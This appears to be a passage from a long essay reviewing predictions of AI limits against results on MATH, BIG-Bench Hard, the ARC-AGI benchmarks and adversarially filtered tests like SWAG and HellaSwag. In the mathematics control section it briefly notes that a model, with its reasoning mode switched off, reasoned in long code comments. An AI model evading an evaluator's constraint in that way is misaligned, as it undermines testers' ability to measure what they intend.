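Mathematical web text also looked unpromising at first. Hendrycks and colleagues added questions and answers from a mathematics forum to the training of a small GPT-2, and its score went from 6.2% to 6.0%. That difference is well within the noise, so it was no evidence against such text, but it also gave no reason to expect Minerva's 25 points. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a general pattern in which many innovations help little or do harm in small training runs but become more valuable as computation grows. Researchers who test a method only on small models can therefore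 reject one that would work on larger models.

### Voting and verifiers

Majority voting works when a model's wrong answers disagree with each other. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives bounds on how well. Let p₁ be the probability that a single attempt gives the correct answer, p₂, p₃ and so on the probabilities of the various wrong answers, and N the number of attempts. If p₁ is the largest, the vote is correct with probability at least

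1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Choosing the most common answer from 64 attempts gives the right answer at least 77% of the time, and with 256 attempts it does so more than 99.99% of the time. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 10%, a vote among 64 attempts is right at most 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt. More attempts therefore stop helping once the most common answer to every problem no longer changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts on MATH already gave 97% of the accuracy available from many more.

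Voting missed many of the correct answers in the samples. Among 256 attempts by the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, at least one had the right final answer on 84.5% of problems, while voting got 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the first figure stays above 68% after removing lucky answers with bad reasoning. A verifier can recover some of the difference, because it can pick a correct solution even if it is rare. An outcome verifier gives one score to a complete solution, and a process verifier scores each step.

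OpenAI compared these methods in 2023 on 500 MATH problems, using a model derived from GPT-4 and 1,860 attempts per problem. Voting scored 69.6%, the outcome verifier 72.4% and the process verifier 78.2%. The verifiers added about 3 and 9 points over voting, which is modest compared with the gains from mathematical text or written steps.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can train models this way on problems like those in MATH because the answers are in a format that a program can mark.

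DeepSeek published the clearest comparison in January 2025. It took the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and, without changing the architecture, trained it with rewards for correct answers and for a required format. The training included no examples of good reasoning to imitate. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad, the average score of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The test has only 30 problems, but a gain of 55 points is too large to be explained by the small sample. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

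Data from other companies point the same way, though they are less clean. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. On these figures, reinforcement learning, together with the longer answers it teaches, raised the score more than a much better base model did.

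It is less clear how much of this is new ability. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva could already produce a right answer to most MATH problems given 256 tries, so a large part of the gain may come from making rare successes common. The distinction makes little practical difference to a benchmark score or to anyone using the model.

### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks meant to test the limits of language models. By 2022 the best models had beaten the average human rater on 65% of them, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Mirac Suzgun and colleagues then built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the selection also dropped tasks for practical reasons, such as having fewer than 103 examples or no human scores to compare with, so the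 23 tasks are not simply the hardest.

The paper that introduced the benchmark also reported that, when the examples in the prompt included written steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's code model Codex did so on 17. Codex beat the average rater on a few of those even when answering directly, so the written steps don't explain all 17. Nobody retrained either model. Most of the tasks had looked too hard because the earlier tests asked for the answer straight away.

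*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that prompt examples with logically invalid reasoning improved scores about as much as valid ones. The examples seem to help more by getting the model to write out steps than by teaching it how to reason.

Beating the average rater is a modest standard, and some of the tasks were easier than they looked. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, notes that most of the problems need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In one task, which involves naming a shape from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. Neither passing nor failing such a task proves much about a model's ability to reason.

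### Was the MATH prediction right?

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good defence, because they wrote that bigger versions of the same models would not be enough, and PaLM's score of 8.8% supports this. Minerva passed 40% after its developers changed the training text, the form of the answer and the method of choosing among answers. The MATH paper had also named written solutions as a direction for research and given roughly the right reason for their failure, so it was useful to anyone who read it as advice on where to work instead of as a forecast.

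The paper's conclusion asks for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". The case against it is that a reader in 2021 who planned around that phrase would have expected a longer wait, and probably some warning. The advance came fifteen months later from a better-cleaned collection of mathematical text, four worked examples in a prompt, and a vote among the model's answers. The architecture and the pretraining objective were unchanged.

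Whether closing the gap took a new algorithm also depends on the threshold. Reaching 40% took nothing that most researchers would call a breakthrough. The prediction looks better at 90%, the gold medallist's score, which models reached more than three years after the paper. In May 2024, a mathematics version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.1% by using a verifier to choose among 256 attempts. That September, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% with single attempts on a subset of 500 problems. It relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, which could fairly be called a new algorithm.

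On balance, the prediction that scaling alone would be impractical was right. The prediction that new algorithms were needed was also right if "algorithm" is meant broadly. In the narrower and more informative sense of the word, it was wrong for reaching 40% and is debatable for reaching 90%.

### A control without written steps

One way to test the dispute is to make a recent model answer immediately, without written steps, as models had to in 2021. If it still does badly, written steps were part of what earlier models lacked. If it does well, better training could have been enough without them.

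MATH can no longer be used for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gets 80–90% on MATH and similar old contest problems without writing out any steps. But its success is unrelated to how hard the problems are, which suggests that it has memorized many of the answers.

A less familiar set of 907 competition problems is a better test. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt shows ten problems with bare answers, and the model must begin its reply with the answer. Opus 4.5 gets 45% right this way, and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of the problems are easy. Opus 4.5's chance of answering correctly without reasoning falls to about half on problems that it estimates would take a strong high-school contestant three or four minutes.

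Extra tokens with no reasoning in them recover 6 of the missing 46 points. Opus 4.5 scores 51% when the prompt adds a count from 1 to 300 before the answer or repeats the problem several times. The extra positions seem to let the network do more computation. The other 40 points depend on what the model writes.

Such a control needs care, because a model may reason elsewhere when its reasoning mode is off. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, Opus 4.5 scored only slightly lower when testers switched off its reasoning mode but left it a programming tool. It reasoned in long code comments instead.

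The result supports both sides in part. When it has to answer without written steps, as models did in 2021, a model from more than four years later still fails on over half of a set of fairly easy contest problems. That is good evidence that written steps were necessary for strong performance. But direct answers have also improved a lot. GPT-3.5 does so badly without steps that the set has too few very short problems to measure its level. The newer model's 45% is above the MATH paper's target, though this set is probably easier than MATH.

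The control may also understate how well models could do by answering directly. Hagendorff (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on chains of thought teaches models to spread their reasoning over many small steps and avoid large leaps between tokens. Asking such a model to answer directly tests it on something its training discouraged. Models might have scored above 45% if developers had put the same effort into training them to answer directly, but developers have had little reason to try.

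### How fast algorithms improve

The claim that a task needs new algorithms is reassuring only if new algorithms take a long time to develop. Researchers usually measure the pace of algorithmic progress by how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, chosen so that an S-shaped function of C − D fits the scores. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the training computation, k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. Families of Llama models that share one training recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability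 therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different values of k, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50. The estimate also depends on a broad definition of "algorithm". Ho and colleagues describe reasoning models as "a notable algorithmic improvement and paradigm shift", so by their definition, the algorithmic advance that the MATH paper called for did arrive.

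The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on AI risk. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match a level other models have already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that this result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so that later models could match them with much less. That makes the higher figures a poor guide to progress at the frontier, but they may still describe how quickly an existing ability comes to need little computation.

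Suppose a task would take a thousand times more training computation with today's methods. The table shows how long algorithmic progress alone would take to cover that factor.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to cover a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, data from 2012–2023 | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3 years |
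| MIRI, low end | 16 | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 1.7 years |

These times may be too short for a developer whose computation stayed constant. Davidson points out that if a method works better at larger scale, part of its measured gain comes from the growth in computation after its discovery. He expects the correction to be small if companies re-measure their progress every few months, but they have not published the data needed to check this.

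Evidence from AI companies suggests that better algorithms did much to close the gap. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan only says "most".

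The pace may also have increased. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the pace doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, about a year apart, when large-scale reinforcement learning arrived. If so, the doubling need not repeat. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning on top of the base model cannot explain that, because the loss is measured before that training begins.

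Extrapolating even the fastest of these rates would not have predicted the result on MATH. Over fifteen months, a sixfold yearly improvement compounds to a factor of about 9, and a sixtyfold one to about 170. The forecast parameter count was more than 10^23 times Minerva's. Average rates describe many small gains over many tasks, but on a single task with a flat curve, one change in how the model answers can improve results more than years of steady progress. For BIG-Bench Hard, that change was adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which worked on models that already existed.

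## The ARC tests and the claim that deep learning could not pass them

The MATH paper called for new algorithms without saying which. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, went further in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He judged that the machine learning techniques of the time, including deep learning, could not meaningfully approach it. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and every language model in the earlier examples was built this way.

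AI systems have now scored above 85% on all three versions of ARC, although on the newest they have done so under only one of two test set-ups. Chollet and his colleagues maintain that the original prediction was right, and their case is stronger than it looks from the scores.

### What an ARC task tests

Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Real grids can be as large as 30 × 30 cells and use up to ten colours. In this small invented example, digits stand for colours and 0 is the background.

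```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 2  →  0 0 0      0 4 7  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 2      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The first example fits several rules. The 3 might fall to the bottom, or the whole grid might flip upside down. The second example rules out the flip, which would have left the 2 in the middle row. In the test grid, two 4s share a column and cannot both land in the bottom cell. Someone who thinks of the 4s as solid objects will stack them, which gives 0 4 0 in the middle row and 0 4 7 in the bottom row. Neither example shows stacking, so the solver has to supply that idea.

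Chollet uses the term Core Knowledge for ideas such as the persistence of objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about age four. ARC tasks are meant to need no other knowledge, so knowing more facts or more language should not help.

The design follows from a theory of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that the person is good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, his measure is roughly

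generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has already met, priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the data it has learned from. The full definition measures all three by the lengths of computer programs. A system that solves a puzzle after practising on a million similar ones scores low on this measure, even if its answers are perfect.

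Chollet also sketched a possible solver based on program synthesis. It would have a small programming language for grid operations, generate candidate programs that turn each example input into its output, and choose among them by criteria such as simplicity. A trained network could help guide the search, but the solver would build a new program for every task.

### Five years of ARC-AGI-1

The first version of ARC had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones for contests. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

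In the first contest, in 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations, a crude form of what Chollet had suggested. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

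The test was also more vulnerable to brute force than it looked. Chollet and colleagues found that the 2020 entries, taken together, had solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute force. The low scores of those years therefore show that neither brute-force search nor bigger language models could get close to a human score, but not that every task required flexible reasoning.

In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which offered more than $1 million in prizes that year. The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with test-time training. A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, but in test-time training the program makes variations of a new task's few example pairs and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win because it kept its code private.

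Weeks later, on December 20, 2024, the foundation announced results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. Later models passed 90%.

Chollet's prediction was about the techniques of 2019, which did not solve ARC. But few readers would have cared about a prediction that applied only until the next new method, and the mention of deep learning suggests a broader claim, that neural networks trained on data were the wrong kind of system. The broader claim was wrong, since both o3 and the ARChitects' model are neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

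### The authors' defence

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the prediction was correct. According to the paper, a base model can only recall patterns from its training data and interpolate between them, so it fails on unfamiliar tasks, even elementary ones. More pretraining adds patterns but doesn't remove the problem. Progress required systems that adapt while they work on a task, which arrived in 2024 as test-time training and long chains of thought. As a control, the paper reports that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026.

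A 10,000-fold increase in pretraining scale had brought little progress on ARC by early 2024. A change of method then brought a lot, while models without the change, which serve as a control, had still made little progress two years later. This is good evidence that scaling pretraining would not have been enough. Few people who predict AI's limits have a control, and fewer keep repeating it on new models for years.

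The control has two weaknesses. First, the foundation's "base" models had received further training after learning to predict text. On ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the category covers standard models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, answering in a single pass. Second, Hagendorff's point about training applies here as it does to the mathematics control, so the test may understate what direct answers could achieve.

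It is less clear whether test-time reasoning was the idea that Chollet had called for. In 2019 he sketched a search through programs in a specially designed language, while o3 writes long passages of ordinary text. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by treating a chain of thought as a program in natural language. The comparison is reasonable, since both methods build something new for each task and check it against the examples, but it is loose enough that many other successful methods would also have fit it.

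Some evidence suggests that the foundation had made this connection before the o3 result. On October 28, 2024, less than two months earlier, ARC Prize published a post called "How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis". By then the advice was to combine deep learning with another method, which has held up much better than the 2019 dismissal of deep learning.

Some very small networks are more direct evidence against the claim that deep learning could not pass the tests. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another network in their report, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights on each puzzle, trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of the evaluation set. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*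 describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

These results are on public tasks, which are generally easier than the private ones, and the networks' developers could draw on years of other people's work on ARC. None of the three networks solves even half of the tasks. Still, all three are plain examples of deep learning, and with almost no outside data they roughly match or beat the 2020 contest winner's score. Researchers in 2019 seem to have lacked a working method more than the underlying technology.

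### Did the models practise?

The foundation also suspects that high scores on the first two versions came partly from practice on similar puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent ARC-like tasks and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. With millions of such tasks, few private puzzles would be really new to the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the foundation says it believes this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

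Their published example comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had clearly seen ARC material, but that alone is weak evidence of deliberate practice, because the public tasks had been online for more than six years and many programs and articles about them contain the same code.

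If the suspicion is right, the scores would not refute Chollet's view of deep learning, because his definition of intelligence excludes skill that comes from massive practice. But they would also be less convincing evidence that models had learned to reason about new problems, which is what the foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting. The authors take a position in between. They think reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, which also lets them get more out of practice on similar tasks.

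The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* is more dismissive. It argues that AI companies can reach almost any fixed target by combining computation, synthetic data and search, and that this does not mean their models think like people. That may be true, but the article concedes that the target was reachable. A reader who used the 2019 prediction to judge what AI would be able to do would have been misled, whether or not the models think like people.

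### ARC-AGI-2

The second version came out on March 24, 2025, with the same format but harder tasks. Many require combining several rules, or applying a rule in steps that each depend on the previous result. The foundation tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept those that at least two had solved, which is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. Testers solved about two thirds of the test grids they tried, so a score of 85% is well above the average tester's.

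| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Not given |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | About $30 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | Within contest limits |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise, so o3's long reasoning, which had worked so well on the first version, essentially didn't help on the second. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, generated artificial training puzzles for a 4-billion-parameter model and then used test-time training on each real puzzle. Poetiq left the model unchanged and built a loop around it that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC Prize verified Poetiq's score, and the same model without the loop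 scored 31%.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on December 4, 2026. Four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the private tasks, and all of their systems ran offline with published code.

These results test a prediction the foundation made in January 2026, when Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the accuracy gap on the first two versions was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". They were right about accuracy, which was a bold prediction when the best contest score was 24%.

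The second half depends on what efficiency means. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading 2026 entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open Chinese language model each write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises their answers. To fit a model of 176 billion parameters onto the contest's hardware, the developers removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each. A contest run covers 240 tasks and used four modest graphics cards for up to 12 hours, which is at most 12 minutes of one card's time per task.

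Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices and no single idea. So if efficiency means the cost of answering, engineering closed that gap too. The contest allows about $50 of computation for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each, nearly 50,000 times less than the estimated cost per task of o3's best run on the easier first version.

Chollet's measure also counts the experience that goes into a system, and large language models are trained on more text than any person could read. A different 2026 result is more interesting by that measure. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than any 2025 contest entry scored, though the private tasks were different, and it still leaves a large gap. So the prediction about new ideas may still hold for systems that have to learn from little data.

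### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, launched on March 25, 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the value of practice.

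A model's score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that never finishes gets 0%. Later levels count for more. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Testers stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, and even a model that finished every level at that limit would score 4%. The models tested at launch therefore left nearly all of the levels unfinished.

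By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score surprised OpenAI, which then examined the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which it says made the model forget. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains the two settings that OpenAI enabled.

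The first setting concerns private reasoning, the text that a model writes before its visible reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past actions and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning from one turn to the next. The second setting concerns long games. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the official harness deleted the oldest messages, while OpenAI's replaced them with a condensed version. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

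The foundation now tests some models in two ways. Its standard harness lets every model carry forward any notes it writes, while its "provider adapter" uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. The two methods give very different results on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
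|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The squared score exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%. But the adapter also made Astra cheaper to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

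In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many news reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is the right comparison for judging how much better the new model is.

The adapter's score seems more relevant for judging a limit prediction, because the question is whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, and people remember why they made their last move. The ARC-AGI-3 paper's warning against harnesses is aimed at software that contains hints about these particular games, whereas keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history are general features that help with any long task. The paper cites a hand-built harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from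 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got about 99% on the public games with a more elaborate harness, which is the kind of result the foundation tells readers to ignore.

The paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in commercial products, as chain of thought had, and that 2026 would be the year of progress on harnesses. Both predictions came true within six months.

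One of the foundation's results bears on the authors' defence of ARC-AGI-1, and on the view that reasoning at test time is the essential ingredient. With the adapter, and with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. This doesn't show that Astra could play well from its training alone, because the setting turns off only one kind of test-time adaptation. A model playing a game still takes many turns, sees the result of each action, and can write things down in its visible replies. The result does suggest that memory across turns mattered more here than long deliberation before each move.

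### Symbols inside a neural network

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 and presented it as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation published the same score but declined to call the model AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning, meaning the explicit use of rules and variables. In "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), he claimed that events had vindicated him.

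ARC Prize's description of how Astra played gives this view some support. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a solver would need a special language for describing grid operations, and seven years later a neural network developed something similar.

Whether this vindicates the critics depends on what they were predicting. Astra strongly supports the claim that good reasoning involves rules and symbols. But it is evidence against the claim that researchers would have to build a symbolic component because a trained network would not develop symbolic reasoning, since ARC Prize presents the rules and the shorthand as the model's own behaviour. Only the second claim mattered for forecasting, because it implied that companies training ever better networks were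 taking the wrong approach.

The contest entries come closest to what the critics recommended. Frieder's agents write programs and run them. ARC Prize gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone award, for work up to the end of June 2026, to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Case and Danger tested a purely symbolic approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their solver, which has no neural network, got 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with NVARC's neural system from 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Systems that mix symbolic methods with deep learning have done well, but in the best of them a language model writes the programs, so the symbolic part depends on the deep learning part.

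### How long each version lasted

| Version | Launch | First score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3 preview, 88% (December 2024) | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Four contest teams (December 2026) | At most 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% (September 2026) | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | None by early December 2026; the best is about 80% | More than 8 months |

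The 20 months for ARC-AGI-2 is an upper limit, because commercial models are not restricted to the contest's hardware and could have passed 85% earlier.

The shrinking times are an imperfect measure of how fast AI is improving. ARC-AGI-1 attracted little money for most of its history, but by the end of 2025 four leading AI companies were reporting ARC scores when they released models, so developers had much stronger reasons to work on the later versions. The tasks also changed from one version to the next.

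A more important difference for predicting limits is that ARC-AGI-1 lasted until somebody found a way to make models adapt at test time, whereas that method already existed when the later versions appeared. Their launch scores were even lower, but developers could raise them by improving the method. At 0.5% in March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 games were much closer to being solved than ARC-AGI-1 had been at 20%. A benchmark's launch score is therefore poor evidence of whether solving it will take a new idea or a few months of engineering.

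The contest version of ARC-AGI-3 has held up better. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, and the games are fully private. The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

The foundation has already shifted its prediction to a different ability. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as firmly in the realm of science fiction, and two months later the ARC-AGI-3 paper repeated that they were well out of reach. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. The same announcement cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician produced with Claude in November 2026. The January prediction did not define a paradigm shift, so it does not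 settle whether the proof is one or is a very thorough use of known ideas.

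## Limits inferred from tests built to make models fail

Models scored low on the ARC tests at launch because people had designed the puzzles to be unfamiliar. Scores on other benchmarks start low because their creators tried candidate items on a model and kept the ones it got wrong, a method known as adversarial filtering. Researchers built still others to expose a particular weakness they suspected. Such tests are good at finding faults but much worse at measuring how able a model is. Several well-known claims about AI's limits nevertheless rest on them.

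### How adversarial filtering works

People who write wrong answers for a multiple-choice test tend to leave clues, such as a typical length or a few favourite words. A model can learn these clues and score well without understanding the questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to keep such clues out of its wrong answers. It has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each gives one caption and the first words of the next, and the model picks the right ending from four.

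1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and nine of them go into a draft of the test.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, they find wrong endings that the classifier easily rejects, and swap two per question for endings from the pool that it finds more convincing.
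4. They repeat this with a new split and a newly trained classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

The final classifier combined four simple models that used features such as length and word choice. Over more than a hundred rounds, accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Paid workers then threw out gibberish and any machine-written ending they preferred to the real one. People scored 88% on the finished test, and no existing model reached 60%.

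Within months, Google's BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. When Zellers and colleagues built its successor, HellaSwag, they investigated how BERT had done this. Hiding the caption lowered BERT's score only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, while guessing would give 25%. The filter had removed the clues its simple classifiers could detect, but BERT could detect others.

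HellaSwag repeated the procedure with stronger models. GPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large itself was the classifier. Every model then scored below 50%.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo, an older model | 59% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

### Why the score says little about ability

Neither BERT nor ESIM+ELMo got worse at common sense between SWAG and HellaSwag. HellaSwag has longer passages and adds how-to articles. ESIM+ELMo scored 26 points lower on HellaSwag, even though nobody had chosen the wrong answers to fool that model.

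A simplified example shows how much question selection alone can change a score. Suppose that models A, B and C each answer 90% of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 1,000 questions that A gets wrong. A scores 0% on these. B also gets half of them wrong, so it scores 50%. C's mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it still scores 90%. The models were equally good on the original questions, so the differences between their new scores reflect only how much their mistakes overlap with A's.

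Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that if a model makes any errors, somebody can build a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of people. Careful annotators often disagree about what a sentence means, so a test could consist entirely of items on which one of them differs from the majority. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He notes that whether they are useful for comparing models is largely a separate question.

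Something like this happened when HellaSwag was built. After filtering, people got only 60% of the questions about video captions right, and several rounds of human checking raised that to 94%. Because of those checks, HellaSwag is far better than the worst case Bowman describes, and the 48-point gap between people and BERT-Large was evidence of a real weakness. But the size of the gap depended partly on the choice of BERT as the filter, and the forecast of a billion GPU-hours started from that gap.

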